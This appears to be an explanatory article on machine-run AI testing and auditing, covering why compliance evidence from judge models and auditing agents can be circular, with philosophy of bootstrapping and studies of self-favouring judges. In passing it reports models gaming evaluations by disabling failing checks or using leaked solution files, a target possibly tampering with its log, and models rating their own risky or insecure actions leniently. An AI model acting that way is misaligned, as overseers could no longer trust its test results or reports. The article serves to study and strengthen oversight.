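# Human oversight of automated AI testing and auditing, and the circularity of machine-generated compliance evidence

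## How AI systems are tested and audited by machine, and where circularity can enter

Automated evaluation uses software to test an AI system. The software, often a language model, may write the test cases, run them or grade the results. Developers use it before they release a model, organisations that buy AI use it to compare products, and some keep it running while a system is in public use. Many offer the results to customers, auditors or regulators as proof that the system complies with a rule.

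The model under test is the target model. A judge model grades another model's output, and an auditing agent is a model that probes a target over many steps to find faults. One model can fill all of these roles, or close relatives from the same developer can share them. The evidence for the target's reliability may then be circular, meaning that it depends on the target, or a model with the same faults, being reliable.

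### Testing, monitoring, audit and compliance evidence

Testing mostly happens before release, under conditions that the tester controls. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts testing with monitoring, which it defines as any measurement of a system after it has been at least partly deployed. According to the report, a good test result does not settle how a system will behave later, because a controlled environment leaves out much of what real users do and the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Continuous monitoring is the automated assessment of a system in use, in real time or close to it.

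An audit is an examination against stated criteria and, unlike a self-assessment, is carried out by someone independent of the party under examination. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration saw a use for both. A developer's own staff have better access to the relevant material, and internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time, but organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. The agency's list of what an AI audit should cover extends well beyond test scores to include whether the system suits its purpose, where its data came from, and whether a person with real authority and no direct part in building the system reviews it. A periodic audit is an examination of this kind that people lead at intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary page for the monitoring study, lists the relationship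 between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

Compliance evidence consists of the records an organisation offers to show that it met a rule or standard, which can include test logs, monitoring data and audit reports. An engineer may use a log to find a bug, and the organisation may later give the same log to a regulator. The second use is more demanding because the regulator was not present for the test and has to trust the method.

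### How to measure a checker

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot for patients and must show that the chatbot never reveals a patient's health record to someone whose identity it has not verified. Of 100 test conversations, 10 contain such a disclosure and 90 are sound. A judge model flags 8 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its detection rate, the share of real faults it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases it wrongly flags, is 10%. Both rates are needed to evaluate a judge, because one that passed every conversation would raise no false alarms and be right 90 times in 100 while detecting none of the disclosures.

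Calculating these rates requires knowing which 10 conversations were faulty, and that knowledge has to come from outside the automated process, for instance from hospital staff who read the transcripts. These outside verdicts are called reference labels. If the hospital used the judge's own verdicts as labels, the 17 conversations that the judge flagged would count as the real faults, and its detection rate would be perfect.

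### Why organisations automate

The plainest reason to automate auditing is the volume of material. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the release report for an open-source auditing tool of that name, describes a trial on 14 models from several developers. Five auditing agents each ran 111 scenarios on every model, producing 555 transcripts per model and 7,770 in all. Five judge models scored every transcript. Such transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need almost 1,300 hours to read them all.

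The same report describes an experiment that took the researchers more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to rebuild in Petri a few months later. The comparison probably overstates how much time Petri saves, since the researchers already knew what the experiment should look like. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective.

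*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists consistency as a main advantage of automatic grading, because every model faces the same scoring criteria. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The results, however, are less repeatable than the procedure. Model outputs vary somewhat even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and when Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly.

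### One piece of evidence, from rule to signature

Producing the hospital's evidence takes six steps. Someone turns the rule into a test, writes the cases, runs the target model, grades its answers, drafts a report and signs it. A language model can now do at least part of each step.

Turning a rule into a test means deciding what would count as breaking it. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline for this. Software picks out passages likely to contain an obligation, a language model rewrites them as structured rules, a judge model flags gaps, and another model call repairs them. The pipeline extracted 51 distinct rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A model marked only a third of them as testable, meaning that they have an objective pass-or-fail criterion. It did not list a check of the system's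 inputs and outputs as suitable evidence for any of these testable rules, so an evaluator would have to look at logs, data or documents instead. For the US health privacy rule, 86% of the 77 extracted rules were marked testable. In the AI Act sample, the pipeline found, on average, 11 of the 20 passages that human annotators had marked as containing rules.

If a rule is left out when rules are turned into tests, later stages won't reveal the omission, because a rule without a test cannot produce a failure. Misreading a rule is as bad, because if the hospital's target model drafts the test and wrongly treats a caller who knows the patient's birthday as verified, the model is then tested against its own mistake. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes compliance testing in highly regulated fields as still largely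 manual and identifies hallucination, the confident invention of false content, as the obstacle to automating it. The paper's method pools the output of several models.

Language models can also write the test cases. Datla and colleagues have a model write both harmless prompts and prompts meant to provoke a violation. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models assess compliance with the EU AI Act, consists of 120 excerpts of technical documentation that a language model generated. If the model being tested writes its own cases, it may leave out the situations it handles badly, because it is unlikely to think of requests it would misunderstand. Petri relied on people to write its starting scenarios. In October 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying ones a person had written. The tool's later documentation,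 Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 such starting scenarios.

Machine-written test cases can also be recognizable as machine-written. When Petri's auditing agents played human users, they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a collection of real chats. This matters because a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test.

Every test has to run the target, but its designers can choose who or what supplies the target's environment. In Petri, the auditing agent plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tools, such as a search of patient files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model used as one of the auditing agents, slipped into the target's role about 10% of the time. A target that controls its own test environment is a greater worry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways models have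 scored well without doing the task, including disabling checks they were failing and finding solution files left in the environment. If the target also keeps the log, it could interfere with the record of what happened too.

Models related to the target are most often used in grading. Suppose a person wrote the hospital's rule correctly, but the judge model shares the target's loose idea of a verified caller. The target reveals the record and the judge passes the conversation. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same cases, so the log shows no failure where the target is at fault. Testing more conversations of the same kind adds more passes to the log. The Network's remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, which in effect means collecting reference labels.

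After grading, someone has to write up the results in the form that a rule requires. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested five models on two such documents, a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law and a digital product passport under EU rules on products and batteries, and collected 800 drafts. A model that drafts the report on its own test can still leave out a failure that the grading recorded. It can also easily overstate a finding, turning "No disclosure in 100 scripted conversations" into "the chatbot protects patient records", which is the version an outsider will remember.

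The person who signs the approval takes responsibility for all this evidence but sees only the part passed on to them. Petri is designed for researchers to filter transcripts by the judge's scores and read the most interesting ones. This exposes false alarms but misses faults that the judge scored as harmless, because nobody reads those transcripts, so Anthropic recommends that users also read a representative sample. Signers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. If software issues the approval too, no one outside the automated chain has reviewed any of the evidence.

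### Four arrangements for checking a model

A model can check its own work, but even in a new session with no memory of its first answer, it runs on the same trained parameters. Because outputs vary so much between runs, a second pass may catch an occasional slip, but it will most likely repeat a consistent misreading of the rule.

A sibling model, from the same developer or with much of the same training, differs more from the model it tests than a copy would, though how much more is hard to say. In a trial by Anthropic, five models judged models from their own and one another's families. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than other judges did, and its ratings of the remaining targets were closer to theirs. Two Claude models, both from Anthropic, agreed more closely than any other pair of judges. Anthropic called the evidence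 of family bias slight, and that seems right. Another judge, o4-mini, was lenient in general, so leniency alone is not evidence of family bias. The Claude models may have agreed because both were accurate or because they made the same errors, and the trial had no reference labels to distinguish the two.

A checker model from another developer does not belong to the company whose product is under test. Its independence is still a matter of degree, because developers train on much of the same public text. In Anthropic's trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores tracked those of both the Anthropic and the OpenAI judges reasonably well.

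A fixed program applies a written rule the same way every time. For example, it can compare an answer with the correct one or search each reply for a patient's record number. It has no learned tendencies in common with the target model, but it misses anything its rule doesn't cover, so a program that searches for record numbers won't catch a broad hint about a diagnosis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider the complexity of the output when choosing between programs and model graders, and warns that deciding to automate can push them toward measuring what machines score easily. A program also isn't necessarily independent of the target model. If the target wrote the program, the program will consistently apply the target's interpretation of the rule.

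### Why accountants may not audit their own work

Financial auditing had a similar problem long before language models. Investors and lenders cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor's opinion of them. If the auditor also prepared the books, that opinion adds little to the information already in them.

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which ACCA reproduces for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), calls this the self-review threat, the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work on which their present conclusion relies. The threat also covers work by a colleague in the same firm and, in an audit, work by another firm in the same network, which is the accounting equivalent of a sibling. The definition does not presuppose bad faith, and the Code deals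 with financial motives separately, as the self-interest threat.

Before an audit firm sells a client another service, it must determine whether the results will feed into the accounts or the controls behind them, and whether the audit team will then evaluate or rely on that work. Where that risk exists and the client is a "public interest entity", a class that includes listed companies, the firm may not provide the service, because under the Code no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level. The exception is advice on matters that come up during the audit. For other clients, the firm must instead address the threat, for example by bringing in a reviewer who had no part in the service. It may also keep these clients' books if the work is routine and takes little professional judgement.

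Under the Code, technology can also create a self-review threat when the accountant's or employer's own knowledge or judgement went into its design. The Code does not bind AI models, and a model may have no counterpart to an accountant's reluctance to admit a mistake. But in both cases, a conclusion that relies on earlier work inherits the errors in that work unless someone who would not have made them checks it.

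Accountants must also appear independent, which means avoiding circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt their objectivity. AI testing raises a similar concern. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see Petri's results as neutral. The transfer changes who maintains the tool, but whoever runs a test still chooses the judge model, and a developer can still choose one related to the model being tested.

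## When a system's report on itself counts as evidence

The accountants' rule against self-review assumes that people's verdicts on their own work deserve less weight than an outsider's. Philosophers have asked whether a source of information can provide any evidence at all for its own reliability. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared using reason to show that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid thought this was useless because an honest man and a liar would both answer yes.

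Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its modern form. The paper's main example is perception, such as when someone looks out of a window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. Others can check by looking too, or by having an instrument read a photograph, but eventually a person has to use their senses to read the result. If a researcher checked a large sample of such beliefs, found that 97% were true, and concluded that perception is reliable, the researcher would have relied on perception for every check. Alston calls this argument epistemically circular because nobody could accept its premises without already trusting perception in practice. It differs from the simple circularity of "p, therefore p" because "perception is reliable" is not one of the premises.

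Alston was more lenient than Reid about circular arguments. If people can have good reason to believe what they see without first establishing that their senses are reliable, they can have good reason to believe the argument's premises, and the conclusion that their senses are reliable follows by ordinary induction. The argument still cannot rationally persuade anyone who doubts the source, because that person will doubt each premise too. Alston later added that a crystal gazer could offer the same defence, because if crystal gazing is reliable, its own record can establish that it is. The defence therefore doesn't help someone work out which sources to trust.

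The crystal gazer's defence doesn't help a regulator who receives a chatbot's report on its own compliance either, because the regulator is trying to work out whether to trust the chatbot. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise sound argument for its reliability draws on that same source. Perception may well be basic, but a chatbot is not, because hospital staff can compare its transcripts with the patient files. Circularity in AI testing usually arises because testers choose to get their evidence from the system being tested when they could get it elsewhere.

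### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of the problem in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with an accurate fuel gauge, but she has never found out whether it is accurate. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right this time. The next day it reads "half", so she believes that the tank is half full and concludes that the gauge was right again. After many days the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

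Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By that standard Roxanne makes no mistake, because her eyesight, the gauge and induction are all reliable. Yet she never checked the tank with a dipstick, and a gauge that always read a quarter too high would have earned the same perfect record. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem remains even if she doesn't generalise from a few days to all days. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "discover" from a single reading that it was always right.

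Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many theories besides reliabilism make knowledge too easy in this way. In a related example of his, a shopper sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and deduces that it is not a white table under red lights. The deduction is valid, but the shopper has not checked the lights. In *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) looks for a solution that still lets experience justify beliefs directly.

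Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, replaces the gauge with a test of colour vision. Someone across the room holds up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so the subject believes it is red and concludes that their colour vision worked. The subject knows before seeing any card that each one will lead to this conclusion, so reaching it confirms nothing. Cohen eventually concludes that no step in the reasoning is wrong, but that the subject already had at the start any reason they have at the end for trusting their colour vision.

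A hospital chatbot that grades its own calls by its own idea of a verified caller builds up the same kind of perfect record.

### How philosophers have tried to break the circle

One remedy is to require that people know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, but this leads to an old sceptical problem. Roxanne would need another source, such as a dipstick, to establish that the gauge is reliable. She would then need a third source to establish that the dipstick is reliable, and eventually she would have to return to one she had already used. James Van Cleve concludes that the only alternative to scepticism is to put up with some easy knowledge.

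Crispin Wright proposes that people are entitled by default to trust sources such as perception, because inquiry could not begin otherwise. Critics reply that this gives a practical reason for the trust but no reason to think it correct. Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is true belief produced by a reliable process, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's own sources. Cohen and Van Cleve object that Roxanne's reasoning would supply that coherent view just as easily.

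The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also surveys other replies, which fault circular arguments for failing to help someone who has doubts. On a view associated with Peter Markie and James Pryor, the only problem with such arguments is that they can't persuade a doubter. Michael Bergmann adds that people who have reason to doubt their own colour vision can't remove the doubt by using it. Both points apply to the regulator, but they don't explain why Roxanne, who has no doubts and nobody to persuade, still seems to have learned nothing.

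Roxanne could write in her logbook every day that the gauge was right again, but she would write the same thing if it were wrong. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false, and Roxanne fails that condition. But Vogel found cases of ordinary inductive knowledge that fail it too, and Alvin Goldman pointed out that a randomly faulty sense would produce contradictions, which its owner would notice.

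Titelbaum similarly argues that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if they are all true.

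Few real self-tests are this uninformative. Cohen grants that the subject of the card test might have seen the colours flicker, which would have been a warning, so seeing steady colours is some evidence of good vision. The evidence is weak, because someone who always saw red as green would also pass. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough to block Roxanne's argument, and that a complete ban goes too far. The useful question for an auditor is how often a faulty system would have passed the test.

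### How much a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a pass as evidence. It is the probability that a compliant system passes, divided by the probability that a non-compliant one does:

P(pass if compliant) / P(pass if not)

An auditor updates on a pass by multiplying the odds of compliance by this ratio. Suppose the auditor starts 70% confident, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. A self-audit passes 95% of compliant systems and 90% of non-compliant ones. Its ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the odds to 2.46 and confidence to about 71%. A stricter audit also passes 95% of compliant systems but only 20% of non-compliant ones. Its ratio is 4.75, so a pass raises confidence to about 92%.

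| Audit | Passes if compliant | Passes if not | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Stricter audit | 95% | 20% | 92% | 13% |
| Self-audit with few false alarms | 99% | 90% | 72% | 19% |

Roxanne's procedure has a ratio of 1, because she records a match whether or not the gauge is accurate. For a judge model, the numerator is one minus the false-alarm rate and the denominator is one minus the detection rate. A vendor who advertises that 95% of compliant systems pass has given only the numerator.

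A model that misreads a rule during a self-audit will probably misread it on every run, and then later passes add almost nothing to the first. If the runs were independent, 29 passes in a row on the self-audit would be slightly stronger evidence than one pass on the stricter audit.

The 90% and the 20% have to come from trials on systems whose faults are already known, for instance because the tester planted them. They hold only for faults like those in the trials. An audit that catches crude disclosures of patient records may miss subtle ones, and its ratio for those will be much closer to 1.

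### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker helps if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose each checker misses a faulty case with probability p. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². If the errors have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the joint miss rate is

p² + ρp(1−p)

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation. If a checker scores 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it catches it, its score has an average of p and a variance of p(1−p). The correlation between two checkers' scores is the joint miss rate minus p², divided by that variance.

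If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% get past both, and at a correlation of 1, 10% do, the same as with one checker alone. An independent second checker therefore catches 90% of the faults the first one missed, while one with a correlation of 0.6 catches only 36%. An independent reviewer who misses 64% of all faults would add just as much as that correlated checker, so choosing the second checker for its accuracy alone can be a mistake. Only experiments can establish how strongly the errors of real models correlate.

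### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

Judge models can agree with each other often and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose two equally accurate judges each give a pass-or-fail verdict on the same conversations and agree on 82% of them. On the other 18%, exactly one judge is right, so each is right on half of those, or 9% of the total. On the 82% where they agree, both could be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between, so each judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

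Assuming that the judges err independently narrows this down a great deal. Agreement of 82% then means that each is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and assuming they do better than chance rules out 10%. With three or more judges, we can estimate a separate accuracy for each. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method of this kind in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the clinicians' verdicts and estimating each clinician's error rates from those answers, until both sets of estimates stabilize. It assumes that, given the true answer, the clinicians err independently.

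That assumption can fail badly when two of the judges are related models. If two related models make identical errors and are each right 80% of the time, while an unrelated third judge is right 90% of the time, the related models always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge on 74% of cases. From these agreement rates, the equations for independent judges would give an accuracy of 100% for the related models and only 74% for the third judge, which is actually the most accurate.

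*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) later relaxed the assumption by using agreement rates to estimate both the accuracy of several classifiers and the dependence between their errors. The method still needed assumptions about that dependence, which the agreement rates alone could not confirm. If people checked a modest random sample to produce reference labels, they would find the siblings wrong about one time in five.

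### Is a model's verdict on another model always circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) claim in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither better models nor calibrated judges can fix this. Their example is an agent that asks a "risk expert" tool about a task. The tool is another language model, and it replies "High risk". The agent's software records this reply as an observation, as it would a database result, and the agent then treats an opinion as a measurement.

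Their theorem assumes that the software treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect how much standing other statements receive. Under these assumptions, one model's output can raise the standing of another's without anyone observing the world. They consider the assumptions typical of current agent software but not logically necessary, and they offer no data.

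Calling the result circular requires a further step. The proof treats the two models' statements as products of the same epistemic process, even when the models are different, but whether they are the same in the relevant way is the point in dispute. Two language models acting as judges can produce the same type of statement and still differ in how much evidence a pass provides. If a judge fails 90% of non-compliant systems and 5% of compliant ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises confidence in compliance from 70% to about 96%. If a judge shares every error of the target, the ratio is close to 1, so a pass barely changes that confidence.

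Romanchuk and Bondar would answer that support for a claim, as they define it, grows only with new observations or with rules of inference that someone has validated from outside, and that a model's output is neither. But a judge's measured error rates are observations, and they come from outside the judge. The definition also seems too strict for ordinary expertise. Patients have good reason to want a second radiologist's opinion, even when it is based on the same scan.

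Their advice on records holds up better than the theorem. They divide tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries; computations, such as sorting; and generators, such as language models. They would never record a generator's output as an observation. A hospital log that followed this rule would separate "the database matched the caller's PIN" from "a model judged the caller to be verified", so an auditor would know which entries to check.

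*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examines more than 193,000 decisions by a model that moderates posts on Reddit. In a random sample, the model's F1 score against human moderators' decisions was only 45.7%. F1 accounts for both missed violations and wrongful removals. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether each decision could follow from Reddit's written rules and classed 92.3% as defensible. Either the human decisions were a poor standard or the auditing model was lenient.

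The paper explicitly assumes that the auditing model is independent and gives four arguments against circularity. One is that an auditor that favoured the moderation model would have given it a low score. This seems backwards, since favouritism would produce a high score, which is what the moderation model received. Another is that more detailed rules reduced the share of cases classed as ambiguous from 18.2% to 7.4%. That is good evidence that the auditing model responds to the text of the rules, but not that it applies them correctly. The paper also reports that the auditing model's internal uncertainty was higher on cases it had called ambiguous, but both signals come from the same model.

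Only the remaining argument uses outside evidence. In one study, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the auditing model's classifications at 0.66. This is real support, but a judge can rank cases much as people do and still set its pass mark too low. A separate trial is more informative about the pass mark because the researchers planted the faults themselves and so knew the right answers without relying on the auditing model. The model's signals, together with a program that compared the cited rules with the real ones, caught 115 of 123 reversed decisions and 54 of 77 decisions with fabricated grounds.

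### When self-tests work

A self-test is informative if a faulty system would often fail it. The hospital could give its chatbot the same request in ten wordings. If the chatbot releases the record in three cases and refuses in seven, at least some of its answers are wrong, and the hospital can tell this without a reference label. Ten matching answers are much weaker evidence that the chatbot is right, because a consistent misreading of the rule would produce them too.

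A failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. The last row of the table describes a self-audit that catches only 10% of non-compliant systems but almost never fails a compliant one. A pass barely changes confidence that the system is compliant, while a failure cuts it from 70% to 19%. The audit is therefore useful to a developer looking for faults, but a pass gives a regulator little assurance, particularly if the developer reports only the passes.

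Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A model may therefore reliably check answers that it could not reliably find. This helps less when the check requires the same understanding as the task, as when a chatbot grades its own calls.

### Proof checkers and what they leave to people

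Lean, a proof assistant used by mathematicians, avoids most of these problems. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. It also lets people who have never met work on one proof, since they can rely on the software to check each other's contributions.

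Lean can check a proof safely even when an unreliable author wrote it. The author has to supply a complete chain of steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that fixed rules of logic permit each one. Fluent writing doesn't help a proof pass, because the kernel doesn't assess how plausible the argument sounds. If a language model submits a thousand bad proofs, the kernel will reject them all unless it has a bug. A wrong proof therefore has almost no chance of passing, which makes the likelihood ratio very large. A bug in the kernel is also unlikely to coincide with the model's mistakes.

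*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the slides of a talk by the software's creator, notes that users can export Lean proofs and check them independently. This matters because Lean is itself written in Lean, which might seem circular. The slides also describe how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved a problem for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, using ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

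On 26 June 2026 Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean formalisation of a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture, assuming only the axioms of mathematics. Some of the machine-written code was horrible to read, but Lean's kernel checks only whether each step follows.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Another talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The AI also proved that, for any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but the theorem alone would also be true of a program that copied its input and compressed nothing. It also does not cover speed, damaged files or larger inputs. The converted program passed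 zlib's test suite as well, which is separate evidence about its behaviour.

Compliance rules are harder to state formally than the behaviour of a compression program. Someone could prove that the hospital's software never sends a record unless a variable called "verified" is true, but that wouldn't protect the records if the software set the variable to true whenever a caller knew the patient's birthday. Many rules also lack a clear pass-or-fail criterion, and a proof checker can't be used on them until somebody supplies one. Datla and colleagues found that most of the rules they extracted from the EU AI Act had this problem.

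The formal statement is therefore the part a person most needs to read, especially if the same model wrote both the statement and the proof. The statement is often far shorter than the proof. The zlib theorem is three lines long, and a reader who understands those lines and the definitions behind them can rely on the kernel to check the proof.

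## Experiments on models as judges and auditors

Proof checkers can verify compliance with only a few rules, so testers mostly rely on judge models and auditing agents. Researchers have measured how often these miss faults, raise false alarms and make the same errors as other models. Most of these studies used code, test questions or models with planted faults, and few used compliance work.

### Bias towards a model's own work

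*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models prefer their own writing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model was then given its own summary and one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. One prompt asked it to choose the better summary, and another asked it to pick out its own. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

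All three models favoured their own summaries by more than differences in quality could explain. Suppose GPT-4 is 70% confident that its summary is better than GPT-3.5's. If neither model is biased, GPT-3.5 should be about 30% confident that its own summary is better, so that the two figures add up to 1. For every pair of models, they added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

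GPT-4 also recognised its own summary in 73.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to recognise their own summaries. Examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for versions trained on unrelated properties, such as length and readability. When the researchers attached false author labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as theirs, but in only one of the two collections. These results suggest, but do not prove, that recognition contributes to the preference. Other studies that Panickssery and colleagues cite found GPT-4 worse than GPT-3.5 at recognising its own text, and less biased.

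When a model chooses between two texts, its choice always reflects both bias and real differences in quality. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented a piece of code or a proposed action in a fresh conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other versions, the same item appeared as the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced it and rated it in a single reply. The team tested ten models on software repairs and tasks such as handling email.

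A suite of tests labelled each software repair as working or failing. When the models rated the repairs in a fresh conversation, their AUROC was 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working repair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. The score fell to 0.92 when the repair appeared as the model's earlier reply and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one go. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing repairs.

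In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In one code review test, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure fix when the fix appeared as its own.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Removing the author's name from a transcript would therefore not help much, but moving the transcript to a fresh conversation would. If the hospital asks its chatbot at the end of a call whether it verified the caller properly, it is asking in the conversation where the bias is strongest. A fresh conversation avoids this bias, but the model could still misread the rule in the same way each time.

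The bias was usually strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced. With code from another model, the same conversation format left the AUROC at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a stock set of examples could therefore measure 0.99 but deploy a monitor that scores 0.89 on its own work. Letting one model reason more brought no consistent improvement. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and not every model showed the bias in every setting, so it is still unclear how much the bias matters in long agent tasks.

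### Tests that found little or no self-favouring

Other researchers have looked for self-favouring in realistic uses of judge models and found little. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview score 8,830 responses for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. The responses came from eight Gemini models, including the judge itself. After controlling for prompt type and system instructions, Keough found that the judge scored models of its own generation 0.06 points worse than older ones. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, scored 582 of the same responses an average of 0.34 points more leniently than the Gemini judge did.

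A judge that is strict with every model may still be less strict with itself, so it helps to compare how it scores its own responses with how it scores a sibling model's. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored its own responses 0.48 points more harshly than DeepSeek did, and those of a model from the same generation 0.54 points more harshly. With about 54 responses from each model, that 0.06-point difference could easily be chance. Another weakness is that Keough had no independent measure of how sycophantic each generation really was. The human check doesn't provide one, since the five raters included Keough and three family members.

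*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the rules their developers publish for them. A model should at least satisfy those rules when its own developer's model is the judge. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The scores were not very different when the team averaged the verdicts of judges from all three developers. A strong bias towards a developer's own model would have produced a visible gap, though including the developer's own judge in each average shrinks any gap by a third. Even this circular test found failures, at rates high enough to embarrass a developer.

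The judges could still all make the same mistake. Under one OpenAI rule, models should respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges gave failing grades to models that explained how to perform CPR, even though the person in danger probably needed those instructions. These grades followed the rule's wording but went against its purpose, and adding a judge from another company would not have exposed the mistake.

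### How often different models make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are often right, so their measure corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure comes to 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gave to each option.

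Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of more than 35 models. The concern about judging models from the same developer therefore extends to models from different developers. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

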